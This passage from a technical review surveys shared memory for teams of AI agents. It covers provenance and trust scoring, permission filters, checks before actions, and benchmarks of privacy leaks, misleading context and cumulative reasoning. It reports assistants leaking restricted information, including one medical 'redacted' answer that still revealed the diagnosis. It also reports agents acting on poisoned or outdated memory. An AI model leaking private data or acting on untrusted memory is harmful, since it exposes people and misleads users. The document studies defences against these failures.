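Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, combine permissions with a graded measure of trust. Their graph, published in August, has eight types of node: users, agents, tools, resources such as documents, messages, memories, claims and actions. Ten types of edge record what happened to a piece of information:

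- **Where it came from:** observed_from, derived_from, summarized_from
- **Who handled it:** written_by, read_by, forwarded_to
- **Who allowed, confirmed or withdrew it:** authorized_by, verified_by, invalidated_by
- **What it supported:** used_for_action

This graph stores a fact, such as a service's dependence on a ledger, as text inside a memory node, and its edges record the text's history. In a knowledge graph like the payments graph, that dependence is an edge. A team could keep both graphs and link each triple to its memory node.

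When an agent searches, the software first removes every entry the agent may not read. A new entry inherits only the permissions that all its sources share. If the Researcher and the Coder may read a contract and all three agents may read a wiki page, then only the Researcher and the Coder may read a summary of both. The search filter checks an entry's own permissions and its direct sources, but not every ancestor. So if the team withdraws access to the contract, a note derived from it through several other entries may stay readable, though its trust will fall.

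The software ranks the remaining entries by similarity to the question multiplied by trust. Trust is a product of six factors, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

trust = S × I × F × P × V × A

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| S, source trust | The lowest trust value among the sources behind the entry, or 0.80 if there are none on record |
| I, integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, by 0.45 if any is private, and by 0.15 if any is revoked |
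| F, transformation | 1, minus 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for a message between agents and 0.03 for each later transformation, but at least 0.35 |
| P, permission | 1 if the agent may read the entry, otherwise 0 |
| V, verification | 1, plus 0.05 for each high-trust ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| A, writer | 0.95 by default |

Suppose the old contract has a trust value of 0.5, and the Coder's overview is a summary that has gone through two further transformations. F is then 1 − 0.10 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0.84, and the overview's trust is 0.5 × 0.84 × 0.95, or about 0.4. The entry about Basalt comes straight from a fully trusted document, which gives it a trust of almost exactly 1.0. If the overview has a similarity of 0.9 to the Tester's question and the Basalt entry has 0.6, the scores are

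Onyx: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
Basalt: 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60

so Basalt ranks first even though the overview matches the question better. The search returns five entries, however, so the Tester may still see and use the overview.

MAP-Graph therefore checks again when an agent proposes an answer or action. The evidence needs a trust of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. If the Tester relies only on the overview, the software lets it answer, wrongly, that Onyx maintains the ledger. It doesn't let the Tester send Onyx the failed refunds, because the overview's trust of 0.4 is below 0.60. Instead, it tells the Tester to verify the information or takes a similar precaution. Before applying these thresholds, the software also blocks any high-risk action whose evidence has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor.

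The threshold applies to the most trusted piece of evidence, so ten copies of a weak claim count no more than one. This keeps the Onyx entries from counting as two independent sources. But if the Tester also cites the test's own log, which has a trust of 1.0, the message to Onyx passes the threshold even though the log contains no information about suppliers.

The result also depends on the labels. The contract is outdated, but it may come from a reliable archive and have a high trust value. MAP-Graph has no edges for updates or contradictions, so it can't detect an expired fact unless someone revokes the source.

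Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks in business, software and research. In each task, four agents took turns and then proposed an action, which the system had to allow, block, redact or send back for verification. A decision counted as a success if it allowed an acceptable action or intervened in any way on an unacceptable one, and as exact only if it matched the prescribed response. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

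| System | Success | Exact decision | Unsafe actions | Unauthorized reads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.52% | 40.37% | 28.81% | No attempts |
| Shared embedding store | 67.30% | 40.93% | 28.37% | 100% |
| Separate embedding stores | 69.15% | 41.63% | 25.59% | No attempts |
| G-Memory, adapted | 66.00% | 37.63% | 29.19% | 100% |
| Collaborative Memory, adapted | 69.07% | 41.85% | 26.63% | 43.08% |
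| MemLineage, adapted | 74.37% | 51.07% | 21.19% | 100% |
| Same labels, no ancestry | 74.67% | 46.41% | 20.81% | 43.08% |
| MAP-Graph | 94.96% | 72.70% | 1.52% | 0% |

MemLineage checks an entry's ancestors before high-risk actions. The three adapted systems keep the main mechanism of the originals but are not full reproductions.

The success scores overstate how well the systems performed, because 1,740 of the 2,700 tasks called for some intervention. A program that blocked everything would have scored 64.4% on success and 42.2% on exact decisions, better than five of the seven baselines on the second measure. MAP-Graph did much better than that while still allowing 90.22% of the harmless actions in the tasks designed to test for overcaution.

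The baseline in the next-to-last row uses the same trust and access labels as MAP-Graph but doesn't trace an entry's ancestors. The 20-point gap between them shows that ancestry matters when restrictions and warnings pass from one entry to another. The gap was much smaller with other models on a subset of 540 tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, MAP-Graph led the baseline 94.26% to 93.52%, and with GLM-4-9B it trailed 86.30% to 88.89%, though it still made the most exact decisions.

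Removing the permission filter raised success from 94.96% to 96.00% and exact decisions from 72.70% to 78.63%, because the agents had more information and the check before each action still stopped nearly all unsafe actions. But every attempted unauthorized read succeeded. A team that judged its memory only by these two scores would remove the filter and let the Tester read the contracts it has no right to see. Removing the check before acting lowered success to 69.44%, and removing trust from the ranking lowered it to 87.37%.

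The software resets the graph after each task, so the experiment says nothing about a memory that grows over months. The constants suggest a problem there. Each transformation costs 0.03, so after 16 of them even an entry based on perfect sources, with the largest possible verification bonus, has a trust of only

0.52 × 1.20 × 0.95 = 0.593

which is too low for an ordinary action. A team that kept building on its earlier conclusions would eventually have to go back to the sources, even if every step had been sound.

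### When the rules and requests are in plain language

MAP-Graph receives its permissions as labels. In *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark from Jilin University and four other institutions, agents have to apply access rules that can change during a conversation. Its 91 invented episodes take place in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with an average of 13 people sharing one assistant. At 2,218 points, someone asks a question. The assistant should answer people who have a right to know, withhold information from others, and not reveal anything that someone has asked it to forget. The combined score multiplies the share of useful answers by the shares of access and forgetting tests passed. These are the office results with GPT-5.4:

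| Memory | Useful answers | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Embedding search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0 |
| Embedding search with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0 |
| A-Mem | 79.2% | 31.0% | 11.7% | 48.3 |
| Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8 |
| REMem, a graph memory | 59.7% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 40.0 |

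No system did well on all three measures. Mem0 had the fewest access violations here but gave the fewest useful answers. Across six models and four settings, the full history had the best combined score in 21 of 24 cases. Linked or graph-shaped storage gave no protection by itself. Similarly, in HEAMS, a graph and a prompt of recent history leaked private details about equally often.

Some leaks came from indirect questions. In one medical episode, a relative without access to the record asked whether it concerned dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. Mem0 gave a reply that it classed as redacted but that confirmed it was dermatology. A filter would have to check the answer, as well as look for forbidden documents, to catch this.

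### Information in the wrong place

An entry that is true and open to everyone can still harm the agent that receives it. Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested this in September in *COMEMBENCH*, using 800 workflows of linked steps. For each workflow, they made a second version with one misplaced item added to the input of one step. The item could be a result from a parallel branch, an unverified result, an outdated version, a record about the wrong entity, or content of the wrong kind. It could also present a finished task as still to do, which might lead the Coder to move the payments service a second time.

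The researchers varied only the memory, keeping the agents and tools the same. The first figure in each cell below is the share of steps completed in the clean version. The second is the share of tested steps that still succeeded with the misplaced item, among those that had succeeded without it.

| Memory | Office and other apps | Programming | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required handoffs only | 74.6% / 97.1% | 77.1% / 89.4% | 63.6% / 60.9% |
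| Full context | 86.9% / 72.4% | 61.7% / 71.9% | 77.1% / 80.6% |
| Shared embedding store | 86.9% / 70.6% | 72.4% / 73.9% | 74.1% / 75.0% |
| Mem0 | 83.8% / 86.3% | 77.9% / 89.1% | 64.9% / 73.9% |
| A-Mem | 85.8% / 87.9% | 58.2% / 63.9% | 71.8% / 71.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that sharing more helps agents make progress but makes them easier to mislead. The results for apps support this, and those for programming partly do. In programming, sharing the full context lowered the proportion of steps completed but raised the proportion of workflows finished from start to end from 0% to 16%. Document search is an exception, since the full context improved both figures, possibly because the agents could compare the misplaced item with correct evidence. The final agent in Li and colleagues' test could do the same when a true entry stood beside the false one. The full context used 672,000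 tokens per task, compared with 489,000 for the required handoffs alone.

### Tencent's Team Memory

Commercial products already include some of these controls. Tencent released a beta of Team Memory, an extension of its open-source agent memory, in August 2026. According to Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), Team Memory stores past conversations, documents turned into a wiki, a graph of how the parts of a codebase call one another, and reusable procedures. Each item has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history. Users can review an item before sharing it and choose which items each agent receives.

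*Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes four levels of access. An item can be open to its owner only, to the whole team, to selected users, roles or agents, or to one particular agent. New items are private by default, so an agent's unchecked note doesn't automatically reach the others. Tencent has published a benchmark result for how well an agent remembers one user, but it doesn't measure how reliable a team's shared memory is.

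Kerner found no process in Tencent's documentation for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, or for resolving conflicts between two agents' memories. Users raised the same concern within hours of the launch. If the payments team used Team Memory and the Researcher corrected its entry about Onyx, the new version would replace the old one, and the usage history might show that the Coder had read the entry. Someone would still have to find and correct the Coder's overview, unless the software could follow a recorded link to it, such as one of Kumiho's Depends_On edges.

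## Does shared memory make reasoning build up across sessions?

Shared memory is meant to spread sound conclusions as easily as it spreads errors, and to let later work build on them. Testing whether it does is harder than testing recall, because three different abilities can produce a good score.

The simplest use of shared memory is to recall a stored fact, such as that Basalt maintains ledger-v2. Another is to reuse a method, such as rerunning the refund test after any change of ledger. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Evo-Memory* with a quadratic equation. An agent that recalls can repeat the solutions to 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0, while an agent that reuses experience remembers the quadratic formula and can apply it to other equations.

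In cumulative reasoning, each conclusion rests on earlier ones. Suppose the Coder finds in March that ledger-v1 rounded down every refund in a foreign currency. In April the Auditor concludes from this that the company owes some customers money. In May the Researcher uses the Auditor's conclusion to work out that Onyx's contract requires it to cover the loss. The Researcher needs recall to find the Auditor's entry, but recall isn't enough if the entry is wrong or the Researcher can't reason from it.

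### Four versions of one team

An experiment could isolate what the graph contributes by running four versions of the same team:

| Version | What an agent can read from earlier sessions | What the gain over the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | |
| Private flat store | Its own notes | Memory |
| Shared flat store | The whole team's notes | Sharing |
| Shared graph | The same notes, joined by explicit links | The graph |

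The tasks would have to form chains in which later sessions need earlier conclusions, as the Researcher's do. All four versions would need the same total token budget, including tokens for writing to the memory and searching it. A graph uses more of that budget on extraction, which leaves less for thinking. The team without memory can use the tokens it saves to work out the earlier conclusions again. If it succeeds, the memory only saved effort. Both shared stores should also return the same amount of text, since a difference in amount alone can determine which does better on a recall test.

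The experiment also needs about 290 tasks per version to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 20% one at the usual statistical thresholds, or somewhat fewer if all versions get the same tasks. Among the team systems, OpenKAGE came closest to this design, but its Minecraft players worked alone on the same goals and never needed a conclusion that only a teammate could reach.

### Reusing experience on unrelated tasks

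Evo-Memory turns ordinary test sets into streams of tasks. After each task, the agent learns whether its answer was right, and the software stores the task, the answer and this feedback. Before the next task, the software searches the store for similar tasks. In ExpRAG, the simplest method, it adds the most similar ones to the prompt as examples. In ReMem, the model can also prune and reorganize what the software retrieved.

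With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average score on tasks with a single answer was 0.54 without memory, 0.59 with ExpRAG, 0.58 with ReMem, 0.55 with Mem0, and 0.48 with a system that stores reusable workflows. ExpRAG raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 0.55 to 0.70, but the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, stayed at 0.17. Wei and colleagues describe these gains as moderate and report stronger results in simulated environments such as ALFWorld, where the household tasks resemble one another.

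Goel and colleagues included the single-answer version in HEAMS, using the same model and six set-ups as in the other tests. The comparison covers AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and a set of function-calling tasks, in which the model must produce the right command for a request.

| Set-up | Correct answers | Tasks solved, of 828 | Agent's tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80.43% | 666 | 1,229 |
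| Recent history | 81.76% | 677 | 1,305 |
| Mem0 | 79.95% | 662 | 1,228 |
| Letta | 81.40% | 674 | 1,243 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 80.68% | 668 | 1,256 |
| MilaMem | 80.92% | 670 | 1,238 |

HippoRAG 2, the only graph-based memory tested, solved two more tasks than the agent without memory. With 828 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so none of these differences is very meaningful.

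The agent seems to have read very little of what it had stored. Recent history added only 76 tokens per message, compared with almost 98,000 on LoCoMo. Perhaps the agent seldom searched its memory, or the store returned almost nothing. In either case, the result doesn't show what would happen if an agent read a useful amount of its past work.

More text might not have helped, because the tasks barely depend on one another. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Evo-Memory runs independent tasks from existing tests in sequence. A competition problem about probability doesn't need the answer to an earlier one about triangles. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so if HEAMS used both in full, the other 600 tasks were function calls. A model that gets four out of five tasks right without help has little to learn from a list of earlier ones. The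 result is fair evidence that memory adds little to skills a strong model already has, but it doesn't show whether reasoning builds up across sessions.

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of memory on recall and method reuse under the same conditions. One was a graph of entities and relations modelled on LightRAG, a document-search system. For the reuse tests, the agents had a bank of successes and failures from other runs. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks with Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4, in that order.

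| Memory | Recall (LoCoMo) | Household chores (ALFWorld) | Programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 5.7 / 22.4 / 7.5 | 8.1 / 17.6 / 14.2 |
| Embedding search | 56.1 / 58.2 / 57.4 | 5.2 / 27.6 / 10.4 | 9.5 / 18.2 / 18.2 |
| Graph | 64.8 / 68.3 / 71.9 | 9.0 / 23.1 / 4.5 | 15.5 / 16.2 / 20.9 |
| Distilled strategies | Not applicable | 7.5 / 32.1 / 8.2 | 12.2 / 17.6 / 16.9 |

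With every model, the graph beat embedding search on recall by 9 to 15 points. On the two reuse tests, it won three of six comparisons and lost three, mostly by small margins. The graph's better recall is therefore no reason to expect better work from a team's agents.

Reading more entries also had opposite effects on the two abilities. On LoCoMo, every memory in this part of the study scored higher with 20 entries than with one. On the household chores, success fell as the number of entries rose from one to five, by about seven points for distilled strategies. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra text draws the model's attention away from its current situation, such as the list of actions it can take. They measured attention in a smaller model and saw a shift in that direction.

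### Does experience matter more than team size?

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, by Wu, Luo and colleagues, presents LLMA-Mem, a system designed for teams that do many tasks in a row. It keeps three kinds of memory instead of a graph: a record of each task, a set of general procedures, and profiles of which agents do well at which kinds of work. Every five tasks, it groups records with similar lessons. If a group contains at least two successes, a model writes a procedure based on them. When an agent searches, LLMA-Mem looks for a relevant procedure first and ranks the candidates by similarity and past success rate.

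In one procedure from the coding tests, one agent writes a first version of the code before the others discuss or change it. The procedure has 24 recorded successes and 22 recorded failures. A later task can reuse this method without needing the result of any earlier task.

Wu, Luo and colleagues tested the same teams with and without memory, using four models on 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work. The score for each task averages the quality of the result and of the agents' communication. By their main measure, teams with LLMA-Mem scored 0.27 to 5.92 points out of 100 higher than those without memory in 11 of 12 cases, and 0.59 points lower in the other.

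That measure suits the question badly. It takes the average score after each task and then averages those averages:

AAS = (1/T) Σₜ (1/t) (S₁ + … + Sₜ)

Here Sₜ is the score on task t, and T is the number of tasks. With T = 100, the first score appears in all 100 running averages and the last in only one, so the first task counts about 519 times as much as the last, although memory should help most near the end. Ordinary averages of the published scores show a gain in nine of the 12 cases, and the mean gain is about 1.4 points. If the benefit grew with experience, the ordinary average should show a larger gain than AAS. It does in only six of the 12 cases, so there is no clear sign that the teams benefited more from memory over time.

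The headline finding is that a small team can beat a larger one over time. Wu, Luo and colleagues tested it on 16 research tasks, and all the teams used LLMA-Mem:

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.2 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 |

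In three cases, a smaller team beat the next larger one by about one point or less. Seven agents still did best with three of the four models, though they used five to seven times as many tokens as one agent. The advice to prefer a smaller team is therefore based more on token use than on quality. The experiment also didn't test teams without memory at each size, so it can't show that memory made the small teams competitive.

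The paper also reports that LLMA-Mem reduced token use by up to 171.7% compared with two other memory systems. A reduction can't exceed 100%, so the figure probably means that another system used 171.7% more tokens than LLMA-Mem, which would be a saving of about 63%.

### Knowledge that grows within one run

AriGraph was an early test of whether a graph helps an agent act, using text games in which the agent had to find treasure, cook a meal or tidy a house. The agent with the graph did better than agents that kept the full history, a running summary or an embedding store. In these games it helps to join facts about the world, such as which room a key is in and which door leads there. The agent built its graph and used it in the same game, so the tests don't show whether a later session or another agent could have built on it.

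Kosmos, a research system that Edison Scientific presented in November 2025, runs many agents for up to 12 hours. In repeated cycles, the agents analyse data, search the literature and add their findings to a shared "structured world model". Scientists who worked with the system reported that the number of valuable findings rose in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 they tested. This could happen because later cycles built on earlier ones, or because each cycle examined something new.

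A structured model could be a table or a list of findings, so the description doesn't establish that it is a knowledge graph. The reported results are for the complete system. To measure what the world model adds, the developers would have to compare the full system with runs in which the agents pass on plain summaries, at the same cost.

### Tasks that need earlier conclusions

MemoryArena comes much closer to cumulative reasoning. Each of its 701 tasks spans several sessions, and the agent needs information from earlier sessions to complete later ones. In the shopping tasks, for example, the agent buys a television in one session and a compatible stand in another. In the travel tasks, people join a group one by one and ask for arrangements that depend on someone else's, such as dinner with Rebecca on the second day. In the search tasks, each session adds a condition that the final answer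 has to meet.

The most relevant tasks come from 40 research papers in mathematics and 20 in physics. Experts broke the main claim of each paper into an ordered series of smaller results, which took eight to ten hours per paper. The agent answers one question per session, and the task counts as solved if the agent gets the last question right. In one example from learning theory, the fourth question requires a bound that the agent had to derive in the second, and the fifth requires the answers to the second and third.

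He and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with 13 set-ups. Four of these used only long prompts, some with other models. Mem0's graph variant and GraphRAG are the most clearly graph-based systems. No set-up solved any of the travel tasks, and only long-prompt set-ups solved more than 1% of the shopping tasks. The table gives success rates on the other three kinds of task and the average over all five, in per cent.

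| Set-up | Search | Mathematics | Physics | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Keyword search | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| Embedding search | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| GraphRAG | 4 | 23 | 60 | 17 |
| Mem0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| Mem0, graph variant | 15 | 19 | 25 | 12 |

On the 221 search tasks, both graphs did worse than their closest flat counterparts, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance. In mathematics, the graph and flat versions differ by at most one task. In physics, GraphRAG leads by two tasks out of 20.

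Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, solved 17% of the mathematics tasks and 15% of the physics tasks with Mem0's graph variant, compared with 37% and 63% with embedding search.

Accuracy fell in every set-up as the sessions went on. In mathematics, physics and travel, where an agent has to reuse earlier results exactly, accuracy fell more slowly when the software returned the original text than when it condensed the record. A short summary such as "the user solved a problem on multi-distribution learning" doesn't contain the bound that the next proof needs. A graph of triples may lose such a formula too.

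Giving agents the conclusions from earlier sessions solves only part of the problem. He et al. gave agents the correct results of all earlier sessions, along with short notes on how to reach them. Success rates rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics and by five percentage points or less in shopping, travel and search.

The 16 points probably overstate what a better memory could add, because the experiment replaced wrong conclusions with right ones, which no memory system can do. In the main tests, agents solved only about 30% of the mathematics questions along the way, so most of the conclusions they carried forward were wrong. Perfect recall of their work would have preserved those errors.

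The travel tasks show the same limit on reasoning. Even with the full history in its prompt, the agent satisfied 48% of the requests that depended on no one else's plans but only 15% of those at the end of the longest chains of dependent requests.

MemoryArena's main results don't include an agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't show how often a model could have answered the last question using just its own abilities and the definitions and background supplied with that question. The benchmark also tests one agent at a time. An agent starting its fifth session knows no more about the first four than a new colleague would, so the benchmark is a reasonable stand-in for a team that works in turns. It doesn't cover colleagues with different roles or several agents writing at once.

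### Other runs of the same benchmark

Huang and colleagues repeated the mathematics tasks with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. It solved 3 of 40 with their graph, 3 with embedding search, 6 with MemoryArena's own keyword search, 8 with A-Mem's linked notes, and 9 with the full history. On the travel tasks, the graph had the lowest partial score, 2.6%, but the highest was only 4.0%. With so few successes, the order could easily change in another run.

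Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, tested a commercial memory system that they develop. MemoryLake isn't a graph, but its design suits chains of conclusions. It stores confirmed conclusions separately from the evidence and gives the conclusions priority in every later session, even if a similarity search would have missed them.

With GPT-5-mini, MemoryLake solved 12 of 20 physics tasks, compared with 9 for the full history and 8 for embedding search. In mathematics it solved 9 of 40, and Mem0 solved 8. Zhan and colleagues note that the margins of error overlap. They also didn't test MemoryLake without its separate list of conclusions, so the results are only weak evidence that shared memory makes reasoning build up across sessions.

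*Momento* (2026) extends the approach to conversations in which an agent uses tools, and the benchmark makes decisions depend on what happened in earlier sessions.

### When a conclusion loses its support

Agents that build on earlier conclusions also need to know what supports each conclusion. If the team discovers that the Coder's test for the rounding error was faulty, the Auditor's conclusion that the company owes customers money is no longer justified, unless the customers' bank statements support it independently.

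*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning with 1,604 questions about 24 invented case files from criminal, medical and financial settings. A program first builds a graph of which events and evidence support which conclusions, and a language model then turns it into a narrative of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some questions are about which conclusions still hold after a piece of evidence, such as a contaminated sample, is withdrawn. The program finds the correct answer by checking which conclusions still have an unbroken chain of support.

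The researchers tested 16 set-ups, including long prompts, document search, Mem0 with and without its graph, and Hindsight. None answered more than 22.4% of the questions correctly. When they gave a model the true graph instead of the narrative, it answered 54.6% correctly.

This is the best evidence that a graph helps cumulative reasoning. An accurate record of what supports what more than doubled the best score. But the program that generated the cases also wrote that graph, and Mem0's graph variant, which had to build its own from the text, stayed below 22.4%. The true graph is also a cleaner input than a long narrative, so part of the gain may come from its format. An agent that records its sources as it works, as in Kumiho or MAP-Graph, would have an easier task than one that has to recover them from prose later. RECON doesn't test that case, because its evidence comes from finished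 files rather than an agent's own sessions.

The true graph didn't make long chains easy either. On questions asking for the steps that link one event to another, the model with the graph was always right at three or four steps but only half the time at ten. Set-ups without the graph got about four in five of these questions wrong even when they found all the evidence. A team could shorten the chains by storing intermediate conclusions, provided they are correct, so that the Researcher starts from the Auditor's result instead of the first payment record.

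*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) applies a similar method across sessions. Its benchmark generates a graph of which facts replace or depend on others in later sessions, then calculates the right answers from that graph. It also covers changes to a deployed agent, such as switching to a new model or migrating its memory. A team that keeps its graph for years will face both, and its new model will have to reason from conclusions that an older one wrote.
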